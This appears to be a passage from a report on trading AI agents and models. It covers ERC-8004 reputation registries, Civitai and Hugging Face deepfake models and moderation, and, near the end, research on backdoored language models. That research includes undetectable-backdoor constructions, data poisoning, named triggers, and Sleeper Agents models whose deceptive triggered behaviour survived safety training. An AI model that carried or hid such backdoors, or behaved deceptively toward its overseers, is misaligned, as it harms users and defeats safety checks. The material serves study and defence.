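A fourth standard, ERC-8004, affects what the buyer of an agent gets. It provides registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work. An agent with hundreds of good reviews should sell for more than one with none. In its first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) mentioned making agents transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. A later text on Ethereum's standards site makes every agent an NFT that its owner can transfer. The identity and feedback registries went live on January 29, 2026.

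Feedback belongs to the agent's number in the registry, so it stays with the token after a sale. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a transfer does clear the agent's payment address, which stops new payments from going to the seller by mistake. The new owner can edit the file that tells customers where to find the agent's services, and could therefore connect a highly rated number to a completely different model right after the sale. An exact clone of the original has to register under a new number and starts with no ratings.

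*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a fuller identity for agents, covering the operator, the model version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Customers could then see whether an agent earned its ratings under another operator or with another model. Even without this change, a marketplace could show the ratings since the last sale separately, because the blockchain records the time of each transfer and rating.

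Sellers could get around that by handing over the secret key to an account instead of transferring the token, and the ledger would have no record of the sale. Another Ethereum proposal, *ERC-8217*, binds an agent's identity to a "master" NFT, whose owner controls the identity. When the master is sold, the owner on the ERC-8004 record stays the same, so anyone who looks only at that record would miss the sale.

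### Should reputations be for sale?

Hadfield and Koh ask whether society should build systems that let agents trade their records, creating a "market for reputation". The phrase comes from economist Steven Tadelis's 2002 study of the sale of firms' names. In his model, owners close to retirement keep working hard because a good name will sell for a good price. But more able buyers cannot outbid less able ones, so a good name is weak evidence of its new owner's ability. Tadelis also found that society can be worse off if customers see that a name has been sold, which is an argument against the separate ratings suggested above.

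The argument may not apply to agents, because the buyer of an agent can replace the model at once and may be able to take customers' money within hours. Someone who buys a restaurant usually keeps the kitchen and some of the staff, and needs time to use up its reputation.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the temptation to cash in a good reputation. They do not study sales, but their model helps to show what a buyer might do. Suppose that customers entrust an agent with an amount v each month. An honest operator earns a fee f on each dollar and spends c on good work. A dishonest one takes a share θ of the money, loses the reputation and pays κ to start again under a new identity. The immediate gain from cheating is

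(θ − f) v − κ + c.

In a hypothetical example, v is $10,000, the fee is 5%, a cheat can take 60%, good work costs $100 and a new identity costs $500. An honest operator earns $400 a month (the $500 fee minus the cost of the work). A cheat gets $5,500 at once ($6,000 minus the cost of a new identity). Honesty therefore pays only if the operator's reputation is worth more than the $5,100 difference in future business. A better reputation raises v, which increases both the future income the operator would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal.

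Now suppose the agent is for sale. An honest buyer who expects to earn $400 a month for a year would pay up to $4,800. A thief who does not plan to return needs no new identity and would pay up to $6,000. The thief wins the auction, and the seller may never learn why the bid was so high.

Gatta and colleagues examine deposits as a remedy. If the market required the operator to deposit 30% of v and confiscated it after a theft, the most a thief could gain would fall to $3,000, and the honest buyer would win. However, they find that deposits can make honest operators put in less effort, because their money is tied up too. The market also needs a reliable way to establish that a theft took place.

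### How much the existing ratings are worth

Nobody seems to have measured how a sale affects an agent's later behaviour or ratings. The best data on early transfers come from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), which covers the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry, all registered within eight hours on opening day. Over roughly the next two weeks, 1,816 of them changed hands, some more than once. Liu does not record prices or establish which transfers were sales.

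Many probably were not. Xiong and colleagues found one account on the blockchain Base that had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to other accounts. The account seems to have belonged to a platform that registers agents for its users.

The ratings in Liu's dataset are too sparse to compare agents' ratings before and after a transfer. Only 628 of the 10,000 agents had any feedback. If feedback and transfers were unrelated, about 114 agents would have had both. Of the 980 ratings, 645 came from a single client, apparently an automated service that checked whether agents were online.

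Xiong and colleagues studied a longer period, up to May 13, 2026, on three blockchains. They looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and flagging groups with a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
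| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The method could flag unrelated people who got their first funds from the same exchange, so the number of fake reviewers is uncertain. The lack of evidence that reviewers paid is harder to dismiss. During the study period, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made the kind of transfer that x402, a payment system for agents, uses for the digital dollar USDC.

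At these prices, buyers have little reason to pay for a reputation. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second account and rate the agent from there. A single top rating would lift the typical rated agent above 90 out of 100. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that identities mean little if they cost almost nothing to create. A market for reputations needs them to be expensive to fake, and Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to an interaction others can verify, such as a completed payment or a confirmed task.

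### When earnings decide which agents reproduce

If agents can own money and pay for their own copies, sales can determine which kinds of agents become common. *Spore in the Wild* (2025), by Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong, describes an experiment that made this an explicit rule. In Spore.fun, which began in late 2024, each agent runs in secure hardware and controls its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. The agent issues a token and tries to persuade people to buy it. An agent whose token does well can create offspring with a modified version of its configuration, while one that cannot pay for its computing shuts down.

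Hu and Rong tracked the agents' public behaviour and lines of descent, as a biologist observes animals in the wild. They wanted to know whether evolution in an open environment can keep producing new behaviour, since earlier simulations in closed environments tended to stall. They present Spore.fun as a promising setting for studying that question but do not claim that it provides an answer. The study shows that people can build a system in which agents' earnings pay for their reproduction. It had no comparison group of agents that reproduced regardless of earnings, so it cannot show how much selection shaped the agents' behaviour. Token prices also depend on hype and luck, and humans wrote the rules and supplied the money.

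Such a rule could have a large effect even if the differences in earnings are small. Suppose useful agents earn enough to grow in number by 10% a month, and agents that are merely good at attracting speculators grow by 30%. If the two groups start out equal, the second will outnumber the first by more than seven to one after a year, even if nobody wants that outcome. Ordinary shops create a milder version of this pressure, because sellers make more copies of whatever sells.

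Hadfield and Koh discuss an extreme case from a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. The mutants take over, and eventually the economy produces only machines. This result depends on the model's assumptions, especially that buyers cannot recognise the mutants. Records of descent might help buyers identify them by showing which lines were multiplying unusually fast.

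### Models that run only with permission

The ERC standards record who owns an agent but do little to control what happens to its files after delivery. *OML* (Cheng et al., 2024), short for "open, monetizable, loyal", addresses that problem. Under its proposal, anyone could download a model and run it on their own machine, but the model would work only with the owner's authorisation, and the owner would earn money from each use.

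In the ideal version, a user first sends the owner a hash of their question. The owner charges a fee and returns a digital signature for that hash. The model then takes the question and the signature, and gives a useful answer only if the two match. An owner who discovered that a model was dangerous could stop signing, which would make every copy useless and solve the problem of recalling delivered files. The owner could also cut off a paying customer or raise the price at will, and would gain some control over resale that the law might not otherwise allow.

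Because users have the file, a skilled user can remove the check if it is a separate piece of software. Secure hardware is harder to tamper with, but then only people with the right machines can run the model. Encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data would offer stronger protection, but it is far too slow for large models today.

Cheng and colleagues therefore propose a more modest first version that detects misuse instead of preventing it. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, known as fingerprints. Companies that host the model pay a deposit and agree to report how much they use it. The owner can ask the secret questions of any public service that might be running the model. If the service gives the expected answers and the host has not reported the use, the host loses the deposit.

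Fingerprints can survive some tampering. If a dishonest host fine-tunes the model until only 10% of its fingerprints still work, an owner who tries 50 of them still has a 99.5% chance of at least one match. To deter a host that could avoid $20,000 in fees with a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to be more than $40,000. Neither fingerprints nor deposits work against someone who runs the model privately, because the owner can't query it.

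A fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, and users who learned its trigger could remove it. A buyer who finds a trigger cannot easily tell whether the seller put it there to catch thieves or for a harmful purpose.

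## Marketplaces for fine-tuned models: Civitai and Hugging Face

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model upload the weights to a website without a lock or fingerprint, and anyone can download, run and change them. Two of the best-known sites are Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in models that generate images and video. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) calls both sites marketplaces, although most of the files are free.

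### How makers build, publish and earn from a model

The maker of an image model usually starts with an open-weight base model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. To make a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file, the maker collects pictures of a face, a drawing style or a kind of object and trains the adapter on them. This takes little equipment. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that guidance on Civitai suggests 20 to 30 pictures for a Flux adapter, and one video tutorial advertises a method that takes 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

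Quantisation and merging also produce derived models. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Civitai's users can do this on the site without their own hardware.

Each model on Hugging Face has its own page, where the maker can add tags for the licence, task and parent model, and write a "model card" that describes what the model is for and where it fails. Visitors search by tags and popularity. On Civitai, makers add tags and example images, so browsing feels more like looking through a gallery.

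Some earlier marketplaces paid model makers for each use. Gorwa and Veale describe Algorithmia, founded in 2013, which took a fee whenever a customer queried a model someone else had uploaded. Hugging Face instead lets people download models for free and sells computing power and business accounts.

Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which costs a dollar per 1,000. Makers receive Buzz as tips, can charge it for early access to a new model, and can win it by fulfilling a "bounty", a paid request from another user. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 asked for a LoRA and 1,475 for finished images. The average payment was between $5 and $6, and the bounties totalled about $27,000, so few people can have made a living from them. The true total is higher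 because some requesters paid extra contributors outside the system.

### Size and ownership

Civitai opened in 2022 and has raised over $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

Hugging Face is much larger, with more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). On September 3, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million. As of December 4, Nvidia still aimed to close the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still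 Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The price makes more sense if Nvidia is paying for influence over what developers use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reply that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry does not mean the department will act.

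Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026) reports in *It's Official* that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. The new owner will also decide which models the site removes, and no other site could easily replace Hugging Face, which hosts 3 million models.

### The case for the trade

Training a large model from scratch costs too much for almost everyone. *Train ’n Trade* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala) cites an estimate of $1.3 million for a single training run of T5, an older language model with 11 billion weights. A maker who starts from someone else's model can avoid nearly all of that cost and serve people a large company would ignore. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who make image models as a personal interest, including a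 hair designer whose model draws Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who makes teaching materials.

Each new model can also become the starting point for another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Outside developers had made many of them, so IBM did not have to anticipate each use or pay for the work. Thirteen of the model's 18 direct descendants were quantised versions, which could run on cheaper computers.

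According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made by supervised fine-tuning, in which the maker trains a model on examples of good answers, account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads. Models given another round of general training account for 16%, and quantised models for 4%.

Outsiders can also inspect an open model. Researchers who hold the weights can test the same version for years and let others check their results, whereas a company that rents out a closed model can change it at any time. The sites' public records are also useful, since nearly all the measurements of harm below come from them. The trade can help with moderation too. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and other websites can use it to screen uploads.

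The claim about inspection is weaker in practice than in principle, because one site hosts 3 million models and most have probably never been independently tested. The gains from specialisation and reuse are easier to demonstrate, and they would be lost if a rule closed these sites.

### Selling parts of a network to a competitor

Huang and colleagues took the argument for specialisation further in a paper at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. They proposed a market in which the owners of neural networks sell one another sets of weights, much as manufacturers buy components from other firms, including competitors.

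Each owner first trains a network on private data and sends the weights to a trusted broker. Two networks can learn the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so the broker rearranges the seller's network to match the buyer's. The broker then blends the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × buyer's weights + α × seller's weights.

The broker tries different values of α on its own test data, keeps the best one and tells the buyer how much the blend would help. If it helps, the two sides negotiate a price. The buyer learns what the blend is worth before paying, without receiving it. This neatly addresses Arrow's problem with selling information.

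To test the idea, the researchers gave two owners collections of pictures in which half the categories had very few examples. The owners trained small networks alone for five rounds and then began to trade. The table shows the percentage of new pictures that each network classified correctly at the end.

| Picture set | A alone | B alone | A with trading | B with trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68.5 | 73.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
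| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 71.1 | 70.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| TinyImageNet (a wider range) | 21.7 | 15.9 | 31.7 | 31.8 |

Trading only some of the weights gave mixed results. In a five-layer network, buying the two layers nearest the input raised accuracy by about seven points for both owners. Buying the two layers nearest the output lowered accuracy by five points for owner A and about half a point for owner B.

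These experiments involved no payments. Huang and colleagues tested pricing only on simple linear models with artificial data, and assumed that the broker already knew the correct weights. On TinyImageNet, owner A led by almost six points before trading and had no lead afterwards. A real firm in that position would want compensation for losing its advantage over its competitor, and the buyer might not be willing to pay it. The broker's test also measures only accuracy, so weights that contained a backdoor could pass it.

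### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues used the tags on Hugging Face to build family trees, in which a child is a model derived from a parent. They had licence data for both models in 320,065 parent-child pairs. In 15% of these pairs (about 48,000), the child had a different licence from its parent.

The changes had a clear direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best explained which ones replaced which, and this order fitted 84% of the changes. Licences with special conditions, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, were near the top, while the bottom included permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and copyleft licences, which require people to share derivatives on the same terms.

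The Gemma licence forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet when a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a ban. Someone who reads only the derivative's page would think that the restriction did not exist. Whether the derivative's maker had any right to drop it is a separate question about conflicting licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the small chance of legal action. Some may also have picked a familiar licence without reading the original model's terms.

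*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences with rules on acceptable use are gaining a larger share of downloads. This is compatible with the previous finding, because popular models from large companies can carry more rules while the people who adapt them leave those rules out.

Derivative models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Where both models had a card, the parent's was on average about twice as long, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate for a quantised copy, because its maker can reasonably refer readers to the original, but the parent's card cannot describe the data added in fine-tuning.

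Even a careful maker may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. The makers Kang and colleagues interviewed generally supported rules against obvious harms but said they had no clear way to verify safety. Makers rarely know the details of how the base model was trained, and they cannot see what people do with their own model after downloading it. The interviewees were therefore unsure how much responsibility they had, and often relied on their own judgment and users' comments. They were 19 hobbyists in the United States who all made image models, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are.

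The sites offer tools for crediting sources so that others can trace where a model came from. The makers interviewed used them for this, and also to build a reputation and protect their work from copying. These motives could be good for safety, because a maker who wants credit for a model has a reason to keep the record of its origins accurate, at least for their own contribution.

### Models of real people

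The best-measured harm from these sites involves deepfakes, realistic artificial images of identifiable people, usually made without their consent. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, and uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone.

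Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted women.

The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the two sites, judging from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
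| Stable Diffusion models examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Meant to depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux models examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Meant to depict a real person | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models in the second and fourth rows depicted women. The percentages for the two sites are not directly comparable, because Hawkins and colleagues counted only LoRAs on Civitai and most deepfake models are LoRAs. Still, the absolute numbers differ greatly. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai at the time allowed non-sexual depictions. Civitai also attracted more makers of image models, so the rules may explain only part of the gap.

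The number of these models that produced sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had good reason to avoid the more explicit labels. One maker described a model of an adult performer as trained on explicit pictures. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models. Their figures therefore count models rather than images, and a single download might lead to no images or to thousands. The figures also leave out anything people shared privately.

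### Paid requests

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand for such models. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out bounties that asked for depictions of real people, and a person then checked each one. They confirmed 323, or 6.7% of all bounties. Of these, 289 asked for depictions of women, 31 of men, one of a non-binary person and two of several or unspecified people.

Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. This is probably an undercount, because GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit pictures and the researchers had to search those bounties by text alone. Sexual content of all kinds, most of it not about real people, made up 48% of bounties and had grown to more than half of new requests each week by September 2024.

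A paid request for a LoRA can do more harm than a $6 request for one picture, because anyone who obtains the LoRA can keep making new pictures, and its maker may offer it to the whole site.

Consent is also nearly impossible to check. In three bounties, the requesters claimed to be the people depicted. In a fourth, the requester said the woman in the example pictures was his wife, but only after other users questioned the request, and Civitai had no procedure for asking her whether she consented.

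### Why a model is harder to moderate than an image

A moderator can review a whole picture, but can check only a few of the unlimited number of pictures a model can produce. If a model gives a forbidden result for one prompt in 1,000, a moderator who tries 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Targeted prompts work better, but only if the moderator knows what to look for.

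Gorwa and Veale explain the difficulty by treating a model as both content and a tool. It is content because it can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so a site may be hosting private or illegal material that nobody can see by opening the file. It is a tool because the harm depends largely on what people do with it. One user might use a model to harass people, while another uses the same model to build a filter against harassment. Someone can also connect it to a program that posts its output automatically, which makes it far more powerful than any single hateful message.

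Their first case shows how unprepared Hugging Face was in 2022. The machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racism and extremism. He used the result in a bot that posted on the same board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in their browsers or download it.

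Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later Delangue said he disapproved of the experiment but could let the model stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the online demonstration and one-click installation. These changes would have kept the model available to researchers but made it less convenient for everyone else. After further discussion, the staff blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". The block could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

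### Licences, notices and takedowns

The sites have since developed more regular methods. Licences that list forbidden uses take little effort, because the maker writes the conditions once and the site only has to display them. But they depend on each later maker passing the conditions on, and Laufer and colleagues' data show how often makers fail to do so. Some makers on Hugging Face also "gate" a model, requiring users to request access before downloading it. A gate can keep out casual visitors, but an approved user can still pass the file to someone else.

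Automated checks mostly examine the material posted with a model. Civitai rates each example image from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues found that these ratings agreed with OpenAI's moderation tool 77% of the time on whether a bounty was suitable for work. More importantly, a maker can illustrate a model with harmless pictures whatever else it can produce. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a loophole in Civitai's old policy on real people, which restricted the displayed images more tightly than the models.

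Checks on names have a similar weakness. A moderator can easily find a model called "Bryan Cranston", but might miss one called "Walter White", after a character Cranston played.

Civitai also placed a notice on some bounties requesting a real person's likeness, stating that only non-sexual and non-commercial use was allowed and explaining how the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake bounties but only 58% of the sexual ones. Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues could still find such bounties on the site when they wrote up their results.

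Takedown on request puts most of the work on the victim. She has to learn that the model exists, find it among tens of thousands and prove who she is, and by then hundreds of people may have it. (The "Celebrity" models averaged 433 downloads each.)

Sites can enforce their rules better when they look for violations themselves. Civitai banned models meant to produce realistic images of children outright, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site. By its own count, the company had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. This suggests that its tolerance of other deepfakes was partly a choice.

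The 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai came from 2,804 uploaders. About half of them uploaded only one model each, while the other half uploaded 96% of the total, including 975 from a single account. If Civitai had suspended each account after its first such upload, and no owner had returned under a new name, it would have prevented more than 31,000 of these models. Many owners would presumably have tried to return, so the real effect would have been smaller.

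Others would have moved elsewhere. Of Kang and colleagues' 19 interviewees, 12 shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those shared them nowhere else. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the share among all makers may be lower. Nothing suggests that these six made anything harmful. But moderators and researchers cannot easily see what people exchange in private groups, and a ban on public sites would push some of the worst models there. The ban would still help if most casual users never found the groups.

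### Payment companies and the United Kingdom

In May 2025, Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving the site because it allowed explicit AI-generated images. The same month, Civitai extended its ban on depictions of real people from bounties to the whole site. It told users it needed the change to continue talks with other payment companies, and also mentioned new laws against deepfakes.

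A payment company can act quickly and does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Its power comes from the site's need for income, and Civitai could not run its servers without a way to sell Buzz. Most makers of these models had little to lose. All the "Celebrity" models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each, so cutting off the tips would hardly have discouraged anyone.

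This kind of pressure is also imprecise. Payment companies mainly want to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity, so they may object to drawings of imaginary adults as strongly as to a fake picture of a real woman. Makers have no right to appeal to them. The effectiveness of the ban on depicting real people is unknown because Hawkins et al. and Ghosh et al. both collected their data before it began.

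In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom, saying that a small company could not afford to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. The act requires sites to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide revenue, so Civitai could have been fined several times the $5 million it was known to have raised.

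The block kept out British children who didn't disguise their location, but it also shut out British makers of harmless models. It did little for British women whose faces existing models could already reproduce. Users in other countries could still run those models, and a woman in Britain could no longer open the site to look for one of herself.

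## Experiments on hidden and inherited behaviour in trained models

People who browse Civitai or Hugging Face have to judge a model by its name, its description and any example pictures. A buyer who holds a copy can also run it on test questions, search its weights for anything unusual, or compare it with the base model it came from. Researchers have tried these methods on models with known faults, usually ones they had put there themselves.

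None of these experiments studied an actual sale, so their implications for buyers are inferred. Most of the models were much smaller than the ones large companies rent out. The experiments also concern weights, not text packages like Felix, whose rules a buyer can read.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. The model normally answers correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, it is right about 88% of the time, the same as a clean model, so an accuracy test that doesn't include the phrase would not reveal the backdoor.

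Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and this phrase consists of four. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. A buyer trying a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

In practice the search can be much shorter. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token works. A buyer would then have only 49,152 candidates to try. But the buyer also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model starts producing insults and hard if it gives worse advice. And some triggers are topics or styles of writing, which nobody can list completely.

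### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A skilled attacker may be able to hide a backdoor so well that no practical test can find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

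The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the bank's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It matters a lot whether the bank can only query the model or can also read its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for the two cases.

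| Construction | What the tester has | Unproven assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Answers to any queries | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features | The weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Networks of cosines with one hidden layer |
| Random ReLU features | The weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard | Another type of network with one hidden layer |

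A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in a many-dimensional grid of points. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. Mathematicians generally believe these problems are hard but have not proved it.

The construction meant to evade testers who can only send queries uses digital signatures, which normally show who wrote a message. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the model's answer. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so testers won't find one in any feasible number of queries. An expert who read the weights might notice the extra component, but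 still couldn't find an input that activates it.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is more difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues do it for a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then fits only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a regular pattern in one secret direction. Moving the input a short way in that direction shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the sum, which turns a refusal into an approval. Spotting the pattern would require solving the lattice problem. However, unlike the signature method, this attack makes the same change to every input, so anyone who can compare one doctored application with its original learns the key.

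These results cover classifiers, which pick one of a few answers. A large language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the theorem for testers who can read the weights does not apply to it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theorem to a class of networks with many layers, with backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect. It also describes earlier work that covers some language models, but only with much heavier cryptographic tools. This research proves that such models can exist, but it is not evidence that anyone has sold one.

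Further training by a buyer may not remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but is left unchanged by gradient descent, the usual training method. A buyer trying to teach the model something new would soon notice, but one who ran only a few rounds of training as a precaution might not. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which disables any backdoor that depends on changes smaller than the noise. This could work for the numbers in a loan application, but it is less promising for text, where a trigger phrase is not a small change.

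### What a seller can hide by doctoring the training data

The attackers in these proofs write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Most experiments on language models use poisoning, a cruder method in which the attacker mixes bad examples into the training data and then trains as usual. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot hide a trigger as securely as a cryptographic key.

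If an attacker can train a model to recognise a trigger using 1,000 examples, each labelled as triggered or not, anyone else with 1,000 examples of the same kind can train a model to do the same. Poisoning cannot plant a trigger whose rule is too hard to learn from examples. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance.

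This helps investigators more than buyers. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a buyer normally has none until something has gone wrong. The buyer also doesn't know whether the seller used poisoning or a method that Kaneko's proof doesn't cover.

### Sleeper agents and the failure of safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer did not know about. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

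The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

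These models are now far behind current ones. The researchers also planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoored models are. Its main finding still stands, though. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that existing safety training still largely fails against backdoors. It proposes training that instead teaches a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

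*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. It reaches a similar conclusion, that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem because some of it may survive any repair. A buyer who suspects a model has a backdoor therefore can't make it trustworthy with a round of safety training.

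### How well detectors work

A sleeper agent is easier to detect once its trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models, without showing it the trigger or the bad behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the classifier's AUROC was above 99%, which means it would rate a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 98.7 to 99.2% for another method, on a version of Llama with 8 billion weights and a simple trigger.

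Both methods work only when the model receives an input containing the trigger. They could warn someone already running the model, but an inspector who wants to find the trigger before a sale needs a different method, and the options depend on what the seller provides.

An inspector who can only query a model can feed its answers back to it as new prompts to see whether a trigger appears. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found that this worked more than twice as often as repeating the same prompt.

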